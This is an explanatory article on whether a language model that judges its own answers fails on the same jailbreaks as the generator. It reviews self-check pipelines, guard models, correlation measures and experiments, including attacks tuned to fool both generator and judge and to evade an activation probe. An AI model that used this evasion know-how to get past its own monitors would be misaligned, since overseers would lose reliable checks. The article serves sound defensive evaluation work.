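# Correlated failure when a language model screens its own output

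## How a language model is used to screen its own answers

A self-check is a safety measure in which a language model reads an answer it has just written and decides whether the answer is harmful. If the model judges the answer harmful, the software around it withholds the answer and shows the user a short refusal. The method takes little work to set up, because a developer who already runs a capable model can ask it one more question instead of building a second model or collecting training data.

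The same model writes the answer and checks it, so a prompt that manipulates the model into writing something harmful may exploit a weakness that also makes it miss the harm when it checks. Two components show correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. Experiments can test whether self-checks fail in this way, and whether a different model used as the checker would fail less often on the same cases.

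In these experiments, the *generator* is the model that writes the answer to the user. The *judge* is the model that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and whether the system should block it. In a self-check, one model does both jobs, with different instructions for each.

### Why a trained refusal can fail

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns what is likely from an enormous body of public text, some of it toxic. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they reward the model for declining harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to refuse requests that involve producing biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2025).

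A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse. The person typing it is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is usually innocent and the attacker is somebody else, who has placed text in a web page, an email or a file so that the model treats it as an instruction when it reads the material on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, separates the two by who the adversary is. (The guide also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker. Here the term covers only text that reaches the model inside other material.)

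Safety training has not stopped jailbreaks. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. A model's original training rewards it for continuing a text coherently, while its safety training rewards it for declining. Once an answer begins compliantly, the model is more likely to continue complying than to refuse partway through. On this account, refusal is a learned tendency that competes with others in the same network, and no separate software enforces it. A prompt that shifts the balance can therefore get an answer to a request the model would have refused if asked plainly.

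Checking the finished answer seemed promising because it avoids part of this conflict. The judge starts a fresh conversation, so it has no half-written answer to continue. It also has the answer to examine, not just the request. An attacker can disguise a request, but for the attack to succeed the answer must contain usable harmful instructions, and these tend to look harmful. This advantage is smaller if the attacker has also shaped the answer to get past a judge.

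Phute and colleagues also argue that self-screening is practical. A judge needs no special training, because language models already have a working grasp of what people mean by "harmful" and can follow a simple instruction without worked examples. A rival defence of the time, which made the model revise its text repeatedly as it wrote, increased generation time by 300%.

### The pipeline

In the design that Phute and colleagues tested, the generator receives the user's prompt and writes a complete answer. The system withholds that answer and pastes it into a fixed question about whether the text contains harmful content. The judge receives this as a new request, without the user's prompt, and is told to reply with one of two set sentences, one for yes and one for no. The system releases the answer only if the judge replies that it is harmless.

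*LLM Self-Check*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a ready-made feature that works in almost the same way. Its sample question is "Is this output illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person?" If the model's reply is yes, the software replaces the original answer with a stock apology.

Some implementation details left to the developer change the results, including how the pipeline handles a judge that returns no verdict. A model that reasons at length can use up its token allowance before it reaches a yes or a no. NVIDIA's default settings treat the empty reply as unsafe and block the answer being screened. A judge can also refuse the screening request because of its own safeguards. In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to count such a refusal as a verdict of "harmful".

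Developers must also decide what the judge should do when it is unsure. The sample instruction in Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* tells the judge to say "safe" in that case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, describes a first-stage judge that is told to err on the side of blocking. Other things being equal, the same model will let through more material, both harmful and harmless, under Google's wording than under Anthropic's. A comparison of two judges therefore also compares their instructions, unless the experimenters use the same wording for both.

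Screening can also delay the answer. Chat products usually show an answer word by word as the generator writes it, but a judge that needs the whole answer cannot start until the generator has finished. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this delay as a main obstacle to using such checks in live products. Some designs save time by having a second copy of the model review the prompt in parallel, but this uses more memory and computation. The paper instead proposes replacing the second conversation with a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations during generation and can interrupt the answer partway.

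### What the judge reads, and which model it is

Some judges read only the prompt. Safety-trained models seldom produce harmful text unless given an adversarial prompt, so Fu and colleagues consider it more efficient to catch the prompt before the generator processes it. They also warn that a judge that sees only the prompt may reject many harmless ones. Such a judge also reads the attacker's own words, including any manipulation they contain.

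An answer-only judge, like the one in *LLM Self Defense*, never receives the attacker's words unless the generator repeats them, but it also lacks context. A list of household products that give off toxic gas when mixed is good safety advice if the user asked what to keep apart, but harmful if the user asked how to hurt a flatmate. A judge that reads both prompt and answer can tell these cases apart, but it is again exposed to the attacker's text. NVIDIA provides sample questions for an input check that reads the user's message, a short output check that reads only the answer, and a longer output check that reads both.

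Whatever the judge reads, it may be the same model as the generator, a model from the same family (one that shares a developer and a base model or training recipe), or an unrelated model. NVIDIA advises developers to consider using a guard model instead if their main model does not reliably follow the self-check question. Guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which NVIDIA lists among the options, are trained specifically to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model can still be related to the generator. Meta built Llama Guard 3 on its own Llama 3.1, so it is related to any Llama model whose answers it screens.

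Product names do not always follow these distinctions. NVIDIA calls its feature a self-check even when the developer routes the question to another model. One of its sample configurations uses GPT-5.5 as the main model and the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Both models come from OpenAI, but it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of their training they share.

### Attack success, misses and false alarms

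Suppose testers send a system 200 harmful requests written as jailbreaks. The generator refuses 150 and gives harmful answers to the other 50. The judge checks those 50 answers, blocks 45 and lets 5 through.

- The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. Without the judge it is 50 out of 200, or 25%. With the judge it is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%.
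- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the judge passes as safe: 5 out of 50, or 10%. Some papers report its complement, the true positive rate, which is 90% here.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the judge blocks. If the testers also send 1,000 ordinary requests and the judge blocks 20 of the answers, it is 2%.

In this example, the attack success rate with the judge equals the rate without it multiplied by the judge's miss rate (25% × 10% = 2.5%). The multiplication works because the miss rate was measured on the same harmful answers that the generator produced. A miss rate measured on other harmful texts could be much lower or higher, and the product would then be a guess.

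A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a judge that blocks every answer has a miss rate of zero. Most traffic on an ordinary chat service is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate affects many users. At 2%, the judge would wrongly block answers in 20,000 of every million harmless conversations.

Anthropic's engineering post measures this trade-off for a judge that reviews the actions of a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer. The judge's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the actions Anthropic counts as harmless, a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees, and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. With both stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%.

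### LLM Self Defense

Phute and colleagues published the best-known early test of the self-check in 2023. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. To get the harmful answers, they used modified requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful test prompts. Each model then judged its own answers and the other model's.

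They ran everything twice, once with the question before the text under examination and once with the question after it.

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, question last | Benign answers wrongly flagged, question last | Benign answers wrongly flagged, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% | 42% |
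| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% | 80% |

Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign answers when the question came first, including a reply about how to open a spreadsheet, and 9% when the question came last. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms in either order.

The relevant comparison for correlated failure is between a model judging its own answers and the other model judging the same answers. On both sets of 50 harmful answers, the other model caught all 50 (100%), while the model that wrote them caught 49 (98%). One miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from near zero to about 11%, and no misses in 50 with a rate of up to about 7%. Llama 2's perfect score on GPT-3.5's harmful answers is also less impressive because it flagged 38% of the benign answers, and a judge that flags answers that readily will catch most harmful ones. GPT-3.5's result is clearer, since it caught all of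 Llama 2's harmful answers and flagged none of the benign ones, but it still caught only one more harmful answer than Llama 2's own check.

(The percentages do not all correspond to whole answers. Llama 2's accuracy on its own output was 94.6%, which cannot come from exactly 100 verdicts, so a few probably fell out of the count. Llama 2 did not always keep to the reply format, and Phute and colleagues sorted the verdicts by hand.)

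The paper's abstract states the result more strongly, as a reduction of the attack success rate to "virtually 0". Calculating an attack success rate requires a count of attacks, but the experiment started with existing harmful answers and measured the share of them that the judge caught.

The choice of answers also made the judge's task easier. Llama 2 often took on the tone of a harmful reply without supplying harmful content, so Phute and colleagues picked out the explicitly harmful replies by hand. This was a sensible way to get a clean test set, but it left out the borderline answers that a judge is most likely to misclassify. They also tried to include a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's internals to optimise the attack text automatically, but could not reproduce it because the training was unstable. Their results therefore cover only prompts written by people.

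The test's largest gap is that it included no attacks on the judge. Every harmful answer came from an attempt to get past the generator alone. The 98% figure is a fair estimate of how GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 handled blatantly harmful text, but it is little evidence of how they would handle text from an attacker who knows about the check.

The method has stayed in use longer than either model. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it, calling it "self-examination", as one of the baselines for a new defence for models that read images as well as text.

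### Where developers use same-model and same-family judges now

Documentation from 2025 and 2026 shows this kind of screening in ordinary commercial use. The judge is more often a smaller model from the same family than the model that wrote the answer.

NeMo Guardrails comes closest to the original design. A developer can add several checks, such as one for inappropriate content and another for leaks of private data, and assign a model to each. If a check has no model of its own, the software uses the general self-check model if the configuration defines one, and otherwise the main model, which talks to the user. The main model therefore checks its own answers unless the developer changes these settings. NVIDIA cautions that its sample questions are only a starting point and that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows them.

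Google Cloud recommends a setup it calls "Gemini as a Filter", in which a fast, cheap Gemini model checks the inputs or outputs of the customer's primary Gemini model. Google lists extra cost, extra delay and a "chance of extremely rare false negatives" among the drawbacks, but gives no measured rate for the false negatives. On the same page, it says its prebuilt content filters are robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. It does not claim that the Gemini filter is independent, but it recommends combining that filter with other layers where a developer expects malicious use.

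Anthropic's guide suggests using Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and inexpensive model, to screen users' messages before they reach the main Claude model, and to screen web pages and other tool outputs for injected instructions. In both uses, the screening model checks the main model's input and comes from the same family.

The most widely deployed case may be Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although it screens actions rather than chat answers. In its "auto mode", a second Claude model acts as a judge and decides, in place of a human, whether a proposed command may run. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the judge is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the session's own model usually takes over and judges its own commands. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose out of the judge's input so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve a command.

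Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several tests that the company ran or commissioned. In one of them, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which a single approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The experimenters had inserted those commands, so the 89% doesn't measure how often the judge would block commands produced by a manipulated Claude.

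In another test, an outside firm made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the judge works, because the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged just 0.09% with the additional safeguards off. The generators resisted nearly every attempt on their own, so the judge had almost nothing to catch.

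Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic warns against reading either figure as the miss rate on real traffic. None of these tests used another developer's model as the judge.

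## What correlated failure means and how it is measured

To find out whether a judge fails on the same cases as the generator, testers have to run both on the same harmful prompts and record, for each prompt, which of them had a breach, meaning that it let through something it should have stopped. The judge's overall miss rate does not show this overlap.

Call the two breach rates p₁ and p₂. If the failures are independent, both components fail on a share p₁ × p₂ of the prompts. This multiplication is the usual argument for adding a second layer: if each layer stops nine attacks in ten, the pair should stop 99 in 100. It holds only if the failures are unrelated. For the general case Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

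joint breach rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two records, with each breach written as 1 and each success as 0. It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same prompts and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so the second term is the covariance, the amount by which the real overlap exceeds the overlap expected by chance. The formula holds for any two yes-or-no records made on the same inputs, regardless of why the components fail.

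Suppose half of a set of jailbreaks get a harmful answer out of the generator (p₁ = 0.5) and the judge fails on a tenth of the set (p₂ = 0.1). The square root is then √(0.25 × 0.09) = 0.15, and the joint breach rate is 0.05 + 0.15ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Share of prompts on which both fail | Judge's miss rate when the generator has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 20% |

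The table stops at 1/3 because the correlation cannot go any higher. The judge fails on only 10% of the prompts, so the two components cannot fail together on more than 10%. At a correlation of 0.33, the generator also fails on every prompt where the judge fails, which is the worst possible case here even though 0.33 would normally seem modest. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the general upper limit on ρ as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller of the two failure rates and p₂ is the larger. The limit reaches 1 only when the two rates are equal, so raw correlations from different pairs of components are not directly comparable.

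Yang tested judges that screen an AI agent's proposed actions, such as commands that would delete data or leak a password. Two Claude models each missed 59 (10.5%) of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their failures were independent, multiplying the two miss rates would give about six actions (1.1%) missed by both. Both actually missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), a correlation of about 0.43. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

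One of these judges did much better when paired with a layer of fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. On their own, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but only seven (1.3%) got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. But a layer can perform badly even if its failures have little correlation with the judge's. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and database actions they weren't written for.

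### The conditional miss rate

The last column of the table above is the *conditional miss rate*, the share of the generator's failures that the judge missed. It equals the joint breach rate divided by the generator's breach rate, so 0.08 / 0.5 gives 16%.

This rate suits a judge of answers better than ρ does. Calculating ρ requires a result from both components on every prompt, but when the generator refuses, there is no harmful answer for the judge to miss. The worked example assumed that the judge has a failure rate over all the prompts. That makes sense for a judge that reads the prompts themselves, but half of those cases never arise for a judge of answers. Testers could get harmful answers to the refused requests from another model, but then the judge would be reading text that the generator never wrote.

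Measuring the conditional miss rate requires only the cases that occur. The 10% miss rate in the earlier example of 200 requests was conditional, so it could be multiplied by the generator's breach rate.

A conditional miss rate cannot show by itself that the failures are correlated. A rate of 20% might come from a judge that misses 20% of all harmful text, or from one that normally misses 10% and does twice as badly on the answers that jailbreaks produce. Telling these apart takes a comparison. Testers can give the same judge harmful answers that no jailbreak produced, which shows whether the jailbreak matters, provided that the two sets of answers are about equally blatant. Or they can give the same jailbroken answers to a different judge. This second comparison is more useful to a developer choosing between judges, as long as both judges have similar false-positive rates. (Phute and colleagues'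 test was of this kind.)

### Other reasons for failing together

Even a clear positive correlation does not establish that two components share a weakness. Some requests may simply be hard for every component.

The same generator and judge would fail together more often if half the requests were hard and half were easy, even with independent failures within each half. Say the generator fails on 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones, while the judge fails on 18% and 2%. Their average failure rates are still 50% and 10%, but they now fail together on 7.4% of requests instead of 5%, and the conditional miss rate is 14.8% instead of 10%. The increase comes entirely from differences in difficulty between requests, so a developer who swapped in an unrelated judge would gain nothing if the new judge found the same requests hard.

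Researchers try to remove the effect of case difficulty by scoring each case, usually by how many other components fail on it, and then measuring how much correlation remains among cases of similar difficulty. The result depends heavily on how they build the score. For the Claude judges and one OpenAI judge, Yang attributes from 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on which components contribute to the score and whether referring an action to a human counts as a miss. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine this share, and that the remaining joint failures do not prove a common flaw.

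A model may also show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it is presented as the model's own. This could raise the miss rate of a self-check even when no attack has impaired the judge's ability to recognise harm. Hiding who wrote the answer might correct the bias without switching models.

In an adaptive attack, someone who knows about the judge searches for a prompt that makes the generator produce a harmful answer and the judge approve it. Two components with quite different weaknesses can fail together under such an attack, because the attacker has searched for the rare prompt that exploits both. A low correlation measured on ordinary jailbreaks therefore does not guarantee that joint failures will be rare under an adaptive attack. Yang's actions came from fixed test sets, and Yang warns against treating the results as protection from an attacker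 who targets the cases that every layer misses.

A shared weakness is only one of several explanations for a poor self-check, and it is the one that gives the strongest reason to buy a different model. To isolate it, an experiment would have to keep the answers fixed, hide or vary their stated author, and use an attack that was not tuned against any of the judges being compared.

### Coincident failure in redundant systems

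Engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier with ordinary software. Some safety-critical systems, including the flight controls of the Airbus A320, run two or more programs written by different teams to do the same job, in the hope that a bug in one will not appear in the others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the results of this approach in *Modelling software design diversity*. The system's reliability depends on how often its programs fail at the same time, which cannot be worked out from the reliability of each program alone.

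In a well-known 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them all on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Even so, when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority result, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some individual programs.

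Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before, and it turns on difficulty. As Littlewood and colleagues set it out, let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x if we pick it at random from all the programs that teams might have written. Two teams that work with no contact at all produce programs that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system might receive, the probability that both fail is

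E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Completely separate development therefore does not produce independent failures. In the review's small invented example, with five possible inputs, a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

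The later paper *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, relaxes the assumption that all teams find the same inputs hard. If two teams use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions. The covariance can be smaller than the variance, and it can be negative if one method is strong where the other is weak. The review treats a negative value as possible in theory but hard to justify for any real system. It says engineers must measure the dependence between components rather than assume they are independent.

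None of these programs faced an attacker. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that the same probabilistic reasoning applies to computer security, where the main objection to redundancy is that an attacker who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a second copy of it. They argue that the gain from a second layer depends both on how good it is and on how strongly its failures depend on those of the first. Ideally, they say, a layer would be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. A judge with this property would have a conditional miss rate below its ordinary miss rate.

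A self-check is only partly like the second copy in that objection, because the second run of the model receives a different text and different instructions. The reliability literature suggests that a change of input can matter a good deal. In one set of operating records that Littlewood and colleagues cite, pairs of computers running the same software survived 82% of software failures, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. In a separate experiment, researchers reran a failed program on slightly altered input, and the chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the bug. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how correlated two runs' failures are just from knowing that they use the same program or model.

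### Three quantities that testers can confuse

The joint-breach formula requires both components to face the same input, and many tests of language model defences do not meet this condition. A serious attacker adapts to the defence in place, so testers commonly attack each defence separately and then compare which harmful requests got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this measures something other than joint breach, and they distinguish three quantities.

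*Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* measures whether the same requests, called behaviours, get past both defences when the attacker writes a fresh prompt for each. *Prompt-level co-failure*, the overlap in the formula, measures whether both defences fail on the same prompt. The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker targets the system with every layer in place.

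None of these measures sets a limit on another. Suppose a filter rejects garbled text and a guard model recognises harmful meaning. An attacker might get the same bomb-making request past the filter with a fluent prompt and past the guard with a disguised one. Co-vulnerability would be high, yet each defence might stop the prompt that got past the other.

Attacking safeguards separately can also make their failures look less correlated than they are. Two of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gave identical results on every shared prompt, a correlation of 1. When the attack searched for prompts against each one separately, the correlation was only 0.58, because the search depends partly on luck and did not succeed on the same behaviours each time.

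The assembled system can be stronger than either kind of separate measurement suggests, because one prompt has to get past every layer at once. It can also be weaker, because the attacker can search for that prompt directly and because layers interact. If one layer rewrites the prompt or changes the generator's instructions, the layers after it receive input that their own tests did not cover.

### Seven safeguards around one small model

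Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and weak safety training. They chose a weak model on purpose, since nobody can study how failures overlap if there are hardly any failures. They surrounded it with seven safeguards:

- a filter that flags improbable text
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks both the prompt and the answer
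- two probes, which are small classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations, one at a middle layer of the network and one at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages Vicuna to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority result

An automated attack that was given the identity of the safeguard then tried to get harmful answers for 100 behaviours from a public benchmark, in three independent runs. A separate language model graded the answers.

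As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which behaviours it succeeded on in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. With no safeguard in place, this agreement can only come from the behaviours, the attack and the grading. Two safeguards therefore have to correlate more strongly than this before their overlap is evidence of a shared weakness.

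No pair's correlation was measurably above the baseline. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates used to set the baseline differed from each other by up to 0.094. Without the baseline, these correlations would have looked like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

Difficulty accounts for most of the overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among these 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They conclude only that the experiment gives no reason to attribute the overlap to particular pairings, not that the safeguards are independent.

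This negative result is little evidence about whether two effective safeguards would fail together, because most of the safeguards tested did almost nothing. The attack succeeded 74% of the time against bare Vicuna, and five of the six safeguards other than the guard model did not change that rate significantly. The sixth, the aggregator, lowered it to 65%. Comparing two safeguards that have almost no effect is much like attacking bare Vicuna twice, so a result close to the baseline is about what one would expect.

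Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled 800 prompts from all the searches and ran every safeguard on each one. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800. The two correlated perfectly because both passed on whatever Vicuna wrote. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, since a perfect correlation may only mean that two safeguards never blocked anything.

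#### The assembled system

Attacks on the six safeguards combined, without the guard model, succeeded 57.3% of the time. Separate tests of each safeguard had predicted 47.3%, the share of behaviours that got past all six individually. Multiplying the six individual breach rates, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, gives about 14%. The combined system did better than its best single safeguard, which let through 64.7%, but by much less than either calculation predicted. Four two-layer combinations were also weaker than separate tests of their layers had suggested, and none outperformed the stronger of its two layers.

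The safeguards interacted on harmless requests too. With all seven active, the system refused 83% of the benign prompts in the benchmark. When each safeguard was tested alone, only 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. Vicuna with no safeguards refused 8%.

#### The guard model

Only the guard model worked well as a safeguard, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. It is also the only case where the published figures allow a rough estimate of the conditional miss rate. On the 100 prompts that one search tuned specifically against the guard, Vicuna alone gave 78 harmful answers, and three of these (about 4%) got past the guard.

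The guard did much worse against a different kind of automated attack, which got through 19% of the time despite trying only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still withstood 81% of the attempts. But most of those would have failed without a guard, because the second attack was also much weaker against bare Vicuna, succeeding only 22% of the time. The two rates come from separate searches with different prompts, so dividing one by the other would not give a true conditional miss rate. Still, the small difference between them suggests that the guard gave little protection against this attack, while a developer who had tested only the first attack would have expected a great deal. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that any figure for overlap applies only to a particular combination of safeguards, attack and target model.

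#### The probe on the model's own activations

Of the seven safeguards, the two probes are the most closely tied to the generator, because they read the network that writes the answer. Fu and colleagues' proposed classifier works similarly.

On ordinary prompts, the middle-layer probe separated harmful prompts from benign ones well. Its AUROC was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when the testers made them plainly. It blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts, because the attack had pushed all their scores below the blocking threshold, into the range typical of harmless text.

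The requests were the same in both tests, so their subject matter cannot explain the change. A prompt that manipulated the generator also disabled a check that depended on the generator's internal state. But the attack was designed to find prompts that would evade the probe, so it was a single attack aimed at both components. The result doesn't show that a jailbreak written only for the generator would also disable the probe.

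#### Limits

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Without the guard, the assembled system again let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted (6.3% compared with 1.3%). But most of the correlation analysis was unreliable, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours with no safeguard, and the three baseline correlations, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, were too unstable to use for comparison. The method works best when defences are poor, so it is harder to use for studying good ones.

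Grading adds some noise. One of the researchers relabelled 618 of the harder answers by hand and found more successful attacks than the automated grader had, but the comparison with the baseline came out the same way.

Both target models date from 2023 and are far smaller than current commercial systems. The experiment covered only single-message jailbreaks from one benchmark, so it does not address long conversations or prompt injection. None of the seven safeguards had Vicuna judge whether its own finished answer was harmful, so the study does not measure the correlation between a model's failures as a generator and its failures as a judge of its own output.

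## Does a prompt that breaks the generator also break its self-check?

The argument that a self-check will fail along with its generator is easy to state. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, made the best-known version of it for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products: if the same type of model writes the answers and checks them, an attacker can compromise both in the same way. In steps, it runs:

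1. The generator and the judge have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to text.
2. Text that manipulates those weights when the model writes also manipulates them when it judges.
3. The manipulating text, or its effect on the answer, reaches the judge.
4. So when a prompt breaches the generator, the judge is likely to miss the harm.

Step 1 is true of every self-check by definition. Step 3 depends on what the developer lets the judge read and on what the attack did to the answer. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which the experiments so far don't support as a general rule. When a meaningless string breaks a generator, the same model can usually still recognise harm. Disguising a request as code seems to impair both generation and judging, and an attacker who targets both can sometimes defeat both.

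### Prompts aimed only at the generator

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested step 2 directly. They attached suffixes to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The suffixes were strings of mostly meaningless text that an automated search had tuned to make the generator comply. The generators were Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all small open models. Without a suffix, Vicuna complied with 4% of the requests and Llama 2 with none. With a suffix, those rates rose to 95% and 45%.

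In separate runs, a judge then read only the prompt, only the answer, or both, and labelled what it read safe or unsafe. Brown and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the generator's answer contained no standard refusal phrase and the judge's label was "safe".

When the judge read only the answer, Vicuna's self-check cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0%, and Llama 2's cut it from 45% to 1%. The self-checks therefore missed none of the 95 successful attacks on Vicuna (0%) and one of the 45 on Llama 2 (2%), though with so few cases the true miss rates could be as high as about 4% and 12%.

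These results don't refute step 2 by themselves, because the judge's input didn't include the suffix, and that may be the only reason the judge wasn't manipulated. The runs that gave the judge both the prompt and the answer are a better test. In those runs, the input included the same suffix that had just worked on the same weights, yet the judge missed only 3 of Vicuna's 95 answers and 2 of Llama 2's 45. Brown and colleagues conclude that suffixes make a model generate harmful text without impairing its ability to classify that text.

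One plausible reason is that the generator and the judge have different tasks. A suffix that makes a model more obedient will get a harmful answer out of a generator, because its task is to answer the request, but a more obedient judge will still label the request as instructed.

The suffixes made the judge more likely to block a request, which did not help the attacker. When Vicuna and Llama 2 read only the prompt, they blocked every attacked request, but they also blocked all 100 harmless requests to which Brown and colleagues had attached a tuned suffix. Vicuna blocked 91 of the harmless requests with an untuned placeholder string attached, and only 2 with nothing attached. A judge that reads the prompt may therefore be reacting more to strange text than to harm, and an attack written in ordinary prose would not contain such text. This objection applies less to the answer-only results,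 because scores in the paper's appendix imply that Vicuna flagged about 3% of its answers to ordinary harmless requests and Llama 2 flagged none.

### Prompts aimed at both roles

Brown and colleagues then prepared prompts meant to both breach the generator and mislead the judge. In the table, the same model is both the generator and the judge, and all figures outside the last column are out of 100 requests.

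| Model | Prompts aimed at | Judge reads | Generator breached | Whole pipeline breached | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Generator only | Answer | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Vicuna | Generator only | Prompt and answer | 95 | 3 | 3% |
| Vicuna | Both roles | Answer | 67 | 67 | 100% |
| Vicuna | Both roles | Prompt and answer | 80 | 21 | 26% |
| Llama 2 | Generator only | Answer | 45 | 1 | 2% |
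| Llama 2 | Generator only | Prompt and answer | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| Llama 2 | Both roles | Answer | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Llama 2 | Both roles | Prompt and answer | 48 | 6 | 13% |

Hiding the prompt from the judge worked best against prompts aimed only at the generator and by far the worst against prompts aimed at both roles. This is probably because an answer can itself carry the manipulation. Hiding the prompt then no longer protects the judge and only removes evidence, including the user's request, which the prompt still stated plainly.

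Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the comparison is imperfect. The generator's breach rates differ between the two conditions (67 and 80 for Vicuna), so the judge screened different answers in each. Their scoring also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so some of the 67 answers that Vicuna's judge passed may have been useless or harmless. If so, passing them was correct and the true miss rate is below 100%.

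The paper also reports that the Vicuna judge's accuracy over all 100 answers in that run was 33%. This implies that it passed the 67 answers that counted as breaches and flagged the other 33, most of which were presumably refusals. The generator and judge therefore failed on exactly the same requests. But the attack was designed to produce this result, so it gives little evidence about whether manipulation spreads from one role to the other by itself. Brown and colleagues had to prepare separate text to mislead the judge, because breaching the generator did not by itself breach the judge.

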